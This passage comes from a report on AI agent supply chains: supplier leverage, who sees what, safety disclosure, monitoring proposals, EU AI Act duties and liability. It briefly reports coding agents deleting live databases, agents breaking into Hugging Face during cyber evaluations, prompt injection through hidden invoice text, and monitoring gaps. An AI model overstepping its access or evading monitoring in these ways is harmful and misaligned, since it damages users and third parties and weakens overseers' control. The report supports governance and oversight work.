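A model supplier has less power over a customer that can easily switch to another model. Nine of the 30 products in the Index let customers choose among models from different providers, and Grok Build does too. Customers of HubSpot's Breeze can't switch models themselves, but HubSpot could do it for them.

Switching also weakens threats that a supplier makes for good reasons. Suppose OpenAI refused to supply models for any agent that makes payments without an approval step. A builder that disliked the rule could move to a developer without such a rule, though it would have to test its agent again with the new model. The rule would therefore probably work only if the few companies behind the main model families all adopted it.

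Open-weight models further limit suppliers' power, because a supplier can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. A builder with enough money can also train its own model. Either option may mean giving up the strongest models, at least for a while.

Very large buyers can make demands of their own. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that under its contract with the US military it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. Supplying the models through the cloud lets OpenAI change the safeguards after the contract begins. OpenAI adds that other AI labs have reduced or removed their guardrails for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI is describing its competitors here, but if it is right, an important enough customer can get a model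 with fewer built-in limits.

Companies that provide computing have leverage over model developers. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month for computing, and Google reportedly pays it 920 million. In April 2026 Anthropic's models also ran in Cursor. If they still run in Grok Build, SpaceX and Anthropic each supply something the other would struggle to replace quickly, so either would take a risk by cutting the other off. Cen and colleagues point out that "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning in loops like this one.

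### Who sees what

A model developer can see the requests that reach its model, but not what a customer later does with the answers. Other parties also see only part of what happens, as the expense claim shows.

| Role | What it can change for others | What it can see | What it usually misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model, its safeguards and who may use it | The text sent to the model and the tool calls it proposes, if the developer hosts it | Whether the employee was paid the right amount |
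| Agent builder | Instructions, defaults and approval steps for all its customers | The run, including tool results and approvals, if the product reports them back | The model's training, and effects that appear after the run |
| Tool provider | What any agent can do through its service | Calls to its own service and their effects there | The employee's request and the rest of the run |
| Deployer | Little outside its own organisation, unless it is a big customer | The effect on its accounts and staff | The model's training and the builder's private tests |
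| Affected third party | Very little without a complaint or a lawsuit | The harm, if she notices it | Which agent caused it, and who runs that agent |

The parties most able to change many agents are therefore often poorly placed to see the harm, and the people who notice it can rarely change the agent for anyone else. Tool providers can be an exception. Railway, for example, could see the deletions on its own service and change how deletion worked.

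Some gaps in visibility are deliberate. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's operator could usually see all its inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. Other gaps come from the way companies divide the work. Neumann and Singh write that typically no party can observe all the components and how they interact. Publishing one component helps only with that component. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, but the scaffolding around it may still be secret. Codex's scaffolding is public, but its model's weights are not.

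### What outsiders can read

Customers, researchers and regulators mostly depend on what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 fields. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no public information about third-party testing. Companies may run tests without publishing the results, but buyers can't take those into account.

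Only four agents in the Index had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues' case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.) All four come from companies that train their own models. When a builder uses another company's model, the most detailed safety document available to its customers may well be the model developer's.

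### Why a test of the model can't vouch for the agent

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model could falsely reassure buyers and regulators. A test of the model might show that it rarely follows instructions hidden in an invoice, but it can't show whether the expense agent's login allows it to change bank details or whether anyone has to approve the change. Chan and colleagues point out more generally that tests before deployment miss what people do afterwards, such as training the model further, connecting it to new tools or arranging calls to it so that it pursues goals more effectively.

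The gap can be large. In *HarnessRisk*, attacks on one model succeeded over four times as often on one agent as on another.

Problems can also arise when every component works as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a service from another company classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot then passes a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply. A moment's stress has made her a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Each component might pass if tested on its own. Neumann and Singh call this kind of build-up a "cascade" and want auditors to examine it directly.

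Testing the finished agent would probably catch this problem, but it wouldn't show which component caused it or who should fix it. There are also too many finished agents to test. If a platform offers four models and ten tools that a customer can switch on or off, the number of possible agents is

4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096

before anyone writes an instruction or grants a permission.

Testing models is still worthwhile, since a few tests can cover models that many products use. Poor results are a good reason to avoid a model, but an agent shouldn't be trusted just because its underlying model tested well.

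### Proposals to join the views

Chan and colleagues examine three ways to learn more about agents in use. An agent identifier shows the recipient of a request that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. An activity log records what the agent did. With real-time monitoring, someone analyses the activity as it happens and may be able to stop an action before it does damage. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that an identifier should show which developer is accountable.

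Identifiers and logs are more useful together. Suppose the expense system pays a claim twice. If the agent builder, the model developer and the expense vendor had all logged the claim under the same identifier, an investigator could compare their records to see whether the agent submitted the claim twice or the vendor's server repeated a single request. Each company could keep its records to itself until something went wrong.

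Two other proposals rely more on people. Companies could share incident reports or let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to internal records.

| Proposal | What companies have done | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifiers | ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests; seven of the 30 agents have stable names and address ranges that websites can check | Six of the 30 present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser |
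| Activity logs | Ten of the 30 provide detailed traces of their actions | Twelve offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit |
| Real-time monitoring | Anthropic monitors live traffic for attacks; five of the 30 let users watch critical actions | Developers can't monitor downloaded models, and each company sees only its own part |
| Shared incident reports | OpenAI, Anthropic and METR published accounts of the break-ins during cyber evaluations | The companies decided how much to disclose |
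| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges in September 2026 | The pledges don't cover companies that build agents on rented models |

Identifiers are technically the easiest, but they work only if companies use them consistently. Perplexity publishes names for its automated visitors, yet Staufer and colleagues report that the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers with generic signatures that got around websites' blocks. Cryptographic signatures stop others from impersonating an agent, but a company can still send unsigned requests. Chan and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another agent, or subagent, so an identifier might not cover everything that acts on a user's behalf.

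**Incident reports** have the best evidence in their favour, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own three break-ins. The PocketOS incident shows the harm in not sharing them. The Railway customer who lost a volume eleven days earlier had described it on a public forum, where the post was easy to miss. A report sent to agent builders could have given Cursor a reason to look for the same danger in its own product, though eleven days is a short time to fix anything.

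**Embedded evaluators** could see things that never reach a system card. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in September 2026. The value of these pledges depends on which records the evaluators can read, whether they can publish what they find and who can dismiss them. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that access can be very useful. It showed that about 700 agents had taken part, which Hugging Face couldn't easily have learned from its side.

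### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A complete log of the expense agent's work would contain hotel bills, clients' names and perhaps a colleague's medical receipt. The more companies hold such a log, the more ways it can leak. *The Role of Governments* mentions an alternative in which researchers run test tasks and study the resulting logs instead of real users' data. That protects privacy, but researchers may miss the unusual things that real users do.

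Chan and colleagues also warn that these measures could concentrate power. If websites accepted only agents with identifiers from a few large companies, a small builder would have to sell through one of them. A company that monitored everyone's agents would also learn a lot about its customers' businesses. Partly for such reasons, Chan and colleagues call for more work on the measures and don't advocate adopting them immediately.

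Recording what agents do probably costs less than reading the records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, but that agents act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. A company can check a sample or have another model read everything, though such a model also misses cases, as the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode does. Small deployers will struggle to afford even these checks. It makes sense to start with high-stakes actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, because a single missed case there can matter more than thousands of harmless ones.

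Trade secrets are the hardest objection to answer, because the company that could fix a problem often competes with the company that noticed it. If SpaceX sent OpenAI full logs from Grok Build, OpenAI could check whether SpaceX was keeping to its terms, but it could also learn how a rival to Codex works. OpenAI has secrets too, and withholds its models' reasoning even from paying builders. EU law requires companies along the chain to share some information, but not everything an investigator might want.

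An independent evaluator bound by confidentiality could look at both companies' records without passing secrets between them. The evaluator would need access to the agent builder and the tool provider as well as the model developer. Someone working only inside Anthropic in April 2026 could have learned one of the three facts that made the PocketOS deletion predictable, but not the other two, which Railway and PocketOS held.

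## Which duties does regulation give to each role?

Companies keep many facts about their part of an agent private, and a law can require them to share some. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most prominent attempt. It divides duties among the companies that make and use an AI product. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their models or systems there, or if people there use their systems' output.

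The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, well before today's agents, but it still covers most of them. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an agent usually counts as an "AI system", and the foundation model inside it may count as a "general-purpose AI model". Each category has its own rules, so both sets can apply to one product.

### Three legal roles

| Role in the Act | Who usually has it | Main duties |
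| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model developer | Inform the companies that build on the model; if it is among the most capable models, also assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Provider of an AI system | The agent builder | If the system is high-risk: manage its risks, make it accurate, robust and secure, keep records, and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | The organisation or person that uses the agent under its own authority | If the system is high-risk: assign competent people to oversee it, and inform the people it helps to make decisions about |

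For HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI would be the model provider, HubSpot the system provider, and HubSpot's customer the deployer. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI is both the model provider and the system provider. A tool provider is neither kind of "provider" under the Act and has duties only as a supplier to someone else's high-risk system.

Since 2 August 2026, system providers have had to let people know when they are interacting with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). This duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Many enterprise platforms leave it to their customers to tell people. If a hotel clerk who answers an expense agent's email counts as interacting with it, the platform has to make sure she is told, whether or not the company using the agent has thought about it.

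### When is an agent high-risk?

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body has to assess.
- Its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

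The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and they aren't binding. It planned to take comments until 23 July before formally adopting them, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

For the listed uses, whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission writes in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a purpose is on the list. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter checks every ranking. Being able to delete a company's live database doesn't make a coding agent high-risk, however little supervision it has. This makes sense if the aim is to protect job applicants and others who can't choose the software used on them, but it means the agent at PocketOS would probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules.

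DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) summarises four limited functions for which a system with a listed purpose can still be exempt. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing them, or prepare material for an assessment that a person meaningfully reviews. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

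In the European Commission's examples for employers, AI systems that schedule interviews or check applicants' professional licences against an official register are exempt. A system that searches job sites and draws up a shortlist is high-risk. A tool that suggests flights and hotels for business trips is not on the list at all. The expense agent probably isn't either, but that could change if the employer used its records to score staff behaviour and set bonuses.

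Builders can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent extracts skills from CVs, another scores them and a third sends the invitations, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system, because together they influence who gets the job.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the draft, classification depends on how the provider presents the product in its instructions, contracts, terms of service and advertising. If these describe a product for all sorts of work and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales page shows a recruiter using the product to sort CVs. DLA Piper thinks this "may set a high bar" for companies that advertise general-purpose products to personnel departments. Makers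 of chat agents would have to accept the high-risk duties or remove such uses from all their materials, and most will presumably remove them.

### A scheduling agent that starts to choose candidates

Suppose a small firm rents a model and builds an agent that arranges job interviews. The agent reads candidates' emails, finds a free hour in the recruiter's calendar and sends an invitation. It also calls an outside web service that confirms each candidate's professional licence. An employer buys the agent. Some months later, the employer's personnel manager adds an instruction for the agent to read all the applications and invite only the five best candidates.

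The table shows who owes what once all the rules apply.

| Who | While the agent arranges interviews | After it starts to choose candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The duties that come with the model | The same, plus a written agreement on information and help |
| Agent builder | System provider: documents why the agent is exempt, registers it, and lets candidates know that it is an AI system | No longer the provider of this system; owes the employer help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use |
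| Licence-checking service | None under Article 25 | A written agreement on information and help, unless the open-source exception applies |
| Employer | Deployer of a system that isn't high-risk | Provider of a high-risk system, and still its deployer |

The employer's position changes because of Article 25, which deals with responsibilities along the chain. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of three things:

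- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system (although a contract can allocate the duties differently);
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The personnel manager did the last of these with one sentence, and she may not know that it gave her employer new duties. The employer must now manage the agent's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements, though it has never seen the model's training data or the builder's tests.

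An employer can also become a provider without buying a recruitment product. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, warns that an organisation can do so by creating an agent to sift CVs. An employee could build such an agent in an afternoon with a product such as Copilot Studio.

If the builder had sold the agent for ranking candidates, it would have had the provider's duties and the employer only the deployer's. This arrangement seems better, since the builder can spread the cost of testing over all its customers. It also gives employers a good reason to buy a product made for the purpose instead of adapting another.

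### What the first provider owes, and how it can avoid owing it

When the employer becomes the provider, the builder must cooperate closely with it. Under the 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, this includes, where relevant, giving the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and providing targeted access for testing. The builder can still protect its trade secrets, and the text doesn't cover what happens if the employer needs to know one of them.

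Under Article 25, the builder owes none of this help if it has clearly told customers not to turn its product into a high-risk system. This exclusion can also help keep the product out of the high-risk class. If the employer ignores it, the employer has all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to carry them out.

The exclusion is defensible, because a firm that designed a scheduler and never tested it for discrimination shouldn't have to support a customer who uses it to reject people. But almost every builder has a reason to add the exclusion, including those whose products make high-risk use very easy, and the employer may not read it until something has gone wrong.

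The draft guidelines limit how far a builder can rely on its terms of service. If the builder advertised the agent for choosing job candidates, the agent was high-risk from the start, regardless of those terms. In that case the personnel manager didn't make it high-risk, and the builder would probably remain the provider. Old sales pages could therefore matter as much as the software in a dispute between the two companies.

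### A written agreement with every supplier

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its models, tools, services or other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

This duty suits a supplier that the provider has chosen and pays. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that agents make the duty much harder to meet. An agent may not connect to a web service until it is running. The service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, and the provider may struggle to get the owner's signature. The licence-checking service, for example, has presumably accepted the builder as a customer but may never have heard of the employer.

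Suppliers that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement. Many web services cost nothing to use, but Schnurr points out that they typically don't have an open-source licence, so it is unclear whether they could be exempt. The exemption could also cover only part of a tool. If the licence-checking company publishes its MCP server's code under an open-source licence, the code may be exempt while the service behind it isn't.

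The open-source exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a company that gives away an open-weight model therefore needs a written agreement with any employer that builds a high-risk agent on it, even though the company doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

The information may also have to pass through several companies. In one of Schnurr's examples, Microsoft offers Copilot and OpenAI supplies the model, so Microsoft may not have everything a customer needs to know about the model. The number of relationships grows when there are several subagents on different models.

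Schnurr worries that suppliers will stop serving high-risk systems if the duty to share information is too vague or too heavy, which would be a loss in fields such as medicine. Large suppliers would benefit from a light duty, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. But the worry is reasonable for a small web service that earns almost nothing from any one agent.

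The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Standard terms would help with regular suppliers but not with a website that the agent finds during a task. The simplest way to comply is probably to restrict a high-risk agent to a fixed list of tools whose suppliers have signed these agreements. This would make the agent easier to oversee but less capable.

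### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The recruitment firm could therefore have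 to comply in December 2027 before all the standards are ready.

Some deployers will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a listed high-risk system, and notify the authorities of the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft form for this in November and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Stricter rules apply to systems that public authorities use. The exemption may not last long for agents, because builders often change their models, tools and instructions, and one of these changes will probably be significant eventually.

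### What the most capable models' developers must test

Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter explains how to find and reduce systemic risks, which come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products that use it.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, every developer covered by the code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer must also look for further risks that its own model might create. The code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the possible causes of harm.

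The developer has to test the model in ways that bring out what it can do, including with tools or scaffolding. For example, it might watch the model take a long series of actions toward a goal, as well as test its answers to single questions. It combines the results with imagined scenarios, estimates of possible harm, incident reports and the work of independent evaluators. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the developer has to restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

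These tests are closer to real agents than tests of the bare model, but the developer still chooses the scaffolding, and a customer's agent may behave quite differently. The code also focuses on large-scale dangers. A model with a hidden bias toward job applicants from certain universities could do harm in thousands of companies without resembling any of the four named risks.

The code also divides responsibility within the developer, which matters when one company both trains a model and runs it as an agent. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the code, which requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance. The developer must also give those people enough money, staff, information and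 computing power. This division might have helped OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, if the people providing assurance had been free to test the agents' isolation themselves.

Sources disagree about how much legal protection the code offers. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can create that presumption, and the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. If the briefing is right, a developer can use its adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that the developer complies.

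### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which appears to repeat a Commission text. Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

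The Future Society and two other organisations want the Commission to go further if necessary, by evaluating models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This is a good point, because a developer decides which scaffolding to test with and can report the results that suit it.

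National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could slow action on agents. If the recruitment agent rejected women more often than men, a national authority might begin with the employer and then find that the cause was in a model that the AI Office supervises.

### Singapore, Illinois and New York

Other governments have concentrated on a single role. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI addresses organisations that deploy agents. Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act address developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models.

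In the recruitment example, Singapore's approach would be aimed at the employer, and the two state laws at the model developer if its model was advanced enough. The state laws wouldn't cover the small firm between them because it isn't a frontier developer, even though it chose the agent's tools and approval steps. A framework for deployers could influence the firm indirectly if enough employers refused to buy agents they couldn't supervise properly. The EU's rules cover all three companies but attach most duties to high-risk uses, so a coding agent's builder may have few more duties in the EU than in New York.

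### Do fixed roles fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is easy to identify. They say these assumptions suit conventional AI better than agents. An agent can find a new tool during a task or behave differently in a new office, and the company with the formal duty may lack the information it needs to fulfil that duty. They add that American software companies have sometimes passed risk management to customers who had little practical control over the risks.

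They also criticise the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. Someone can check whether an image classifier has recognised a cat, but there may be no single correct answer when an agent distributes scarce housing assistance, because it must weigh need, efficiency and local priorities.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, similarly criticise regulation in general for usually assuming that whoever carries out an activity knows the risks and can control them. With agents, a supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons, may not know that it has created a risk, or may supply a harmless part that becomes dangerous only in combination with others. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the agent, but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

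*Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report from The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, makes a more favourable case. It argues that the Act can be applied to agents along the chain. Oueslati co-wrote the report, and Gardhouse and colleagues build on its analysis. The two positions are compatible because the Act can apply to a model developer, an agent builder and an employer at once and still handle some of the risks between them badly.

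The roles are also less fixed than the criticism suggests, because Article 25 moves the provider's duties when someone else changes the product. In the recruitment example, the new provider is fairly easy to identify because a person gave the agent a new purpose. But the duties move only when a person does something, which is a weakness. Suppose the personnel manager had only told the agent to fill the interview slots quickly, and it had started to ignore applicants who seemed unlikely to reply. The agent would be influencing who gets a job, but nobody would have changed its intended purpose, so it isn't clear that anyone would have become the provider of a high-risk system.

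A duty to check periodically what an agent actually does, and to reclassify it if its work has changed, would address this problem more directly than extra roles. Extra roles wouldn't solve it, because whoever filled them would still have to notice what the agent was doing. The employer could see that some applicants were never invited, but it would need the builder's logs to find out why.

The Act's duties to share information also leave a large gap, because the written agreements and the first provider's help are required only when someone has a high-risk system. The agent at PocketOS was writing code, so even with every high-risk rule in force, Article 25 would probably not have required Railway to tell Cursor that its interface deleted volumes immediately.

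## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the person it harmed doesn't get the money. She has to sue under liability law, nearly all of which is older than AI agents. Companies use contracts to decide which of them bears the loss in the end.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright. Nobody can sue the agent itself, so a claimant has to find a person or company that is legally responsible for it. There are four main legal routes for doing this.

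| Route | What the claimant has to show | Whom it can reach | Where it tends to fail with AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | A company owed her reasonable care, didn't take it, and so caused her loss | Anyone in the chain | She has to prove which company was careless |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect harmed her | Makers, and often importers and sellers | Courts may not treat software as a product, and many financial losses don't count |
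| Agency | Someone acted on another's behalf | The party they acted for, and sometimes the one who acted | A program isn't an agent in the legal sense |
| Contract | The other side broke a promise | Only those who made the contract | The terms often exclude or cap what she can recover |

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for someone else, who is usually legally responsible for what the agent does within its authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its AI expense agent acted on its own, though it can sometimes argue this about a human employee.

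### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a passenger who asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answers. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had been negligent, and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

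The airline was liable because it had put the chatbot on its website, so the passenger didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or trained its model. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. Those courts would probably be no more lenient with a company whose software also books the ticket.

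*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a claimant can also hold a supplier liable. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software to screen applicants rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't his prospective employer. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

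The legal agent in this theory is Workday the company, not its software. The theory depends on how much of the employer's own work the supplier does. A supplier that only sells a spreadsheet doesn't take over a hiring decision when an employer sorts candidates with it, but an AI agent that reads applications and sends rejections does a lot of the employer's work. If the theory succeeds at trial, a supplier's liability could grow with its product's autonomy. However, the theory is based on discrimination law and may not apply to an agent that deletes a database.

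### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* decided

The best-known appeal ruling on AI agents comes from Amazon's suit over Perplexity's Comet browser and is about permission to access a website. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store while the case went on. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

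On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Amazon relied on two laws against computer intrusion, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its California counterpart. Both require the defendant to have "accessed" a computer. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user gives Comet's agent a task on Amazon, the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

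The court reached this result by following the data. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes the steps:

1. The user tells the agent what to find.
2. Her own browser contacts Amazon and displays the page.
3. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers return instructions for navigating the page, and her browser carries them out.

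Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also reasoned that the CFAA concerns access by a person, and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026). It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges.

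McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, criticised the district court's decision, which he had earlier called "a shockingly poor effort". But the appeal ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, the judges limited it to the evidence before them, and the case has gone back to the district court. Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service or committed some other civil wrong. The ruling also doesn't settle who pays if Comet buys the wrong thing.

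The answer might be different for ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI's machines contact the shop directly. A court might care more that the user still gives the task, but OpenAI couldn't rely on the same description of the data's path. A builder that wants Perplexity's protection therefore has a legal reason to run its agent on users' own devices, where the agent may also have access to more of their files.

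The reasoning is even less helpful to a company that runs its own agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusions under the same Californian law that Amazon used. OpenAI was running the agents itself in the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't argue that a customer was the one who gained access. OpenAI is contesting the suit and may still have a defence, because these laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, according to Dickinson Wright, and a company may not have known what its agents were doing.

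### Europe's new rules on defective software

An injured person in the EU will often find it easier to claim under product liability than negligence, because she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She still has to prove that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law.

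The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. In the US, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product. A US court let product liability claims against the maker of an AI chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but other American courts don't have to follow that decision.

The manufacturer of an AI agent would usually be its builder. A model that the builder rents can be a component. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the builder integrated it or agreed to its integration. Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start), just making a connection technically possible doesn't count as agreement. This matters for agents that find tools while they run. If a builder supports MCP and the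 user connects a faulty server, the builder hasn't necessarily made that server part of its product.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage, and the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. Suppose an agent on a family's computer destroys photographs that cost 3,000 euros to recover, and both the builder's scaffolding and the developer's model were defective. The family can claim the full 3,000 euros from the builder alone. The builder can pursue the model developer for its share, but if the developer has gone bankrupt, the builder bears the shortfall. Neither company can use its terms of service to avoid liability to the family.

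The directive also deals with the problem that companies hold most of the evidence. A court can order a company to disclose its evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. An employee with no access to an agent's logs has a much better chance of proving a claim under these rules than under ordinary negligence law.

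But the rules cover only certain harm to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its lost bookings, because it is a company and used the data for business. An employee whose agent pays the wrong account has a purely financial loss, which isn't covered either. So the directive leaves out much of the harm that today's agents are likely to cause at work.

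Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes code to OpenClaw is therefore probably not liable, but a company that puts the same code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Steinberger's "cottage industry" of firms selling easier installation could therefore carry more liability in Europe than the people who wrote the program. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because a company may give one away to sell hosting or other services, which looks commercial.

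A maker can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which developers have discussed publicly for years. The EU had planned a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but the Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

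### California rules out one excuse

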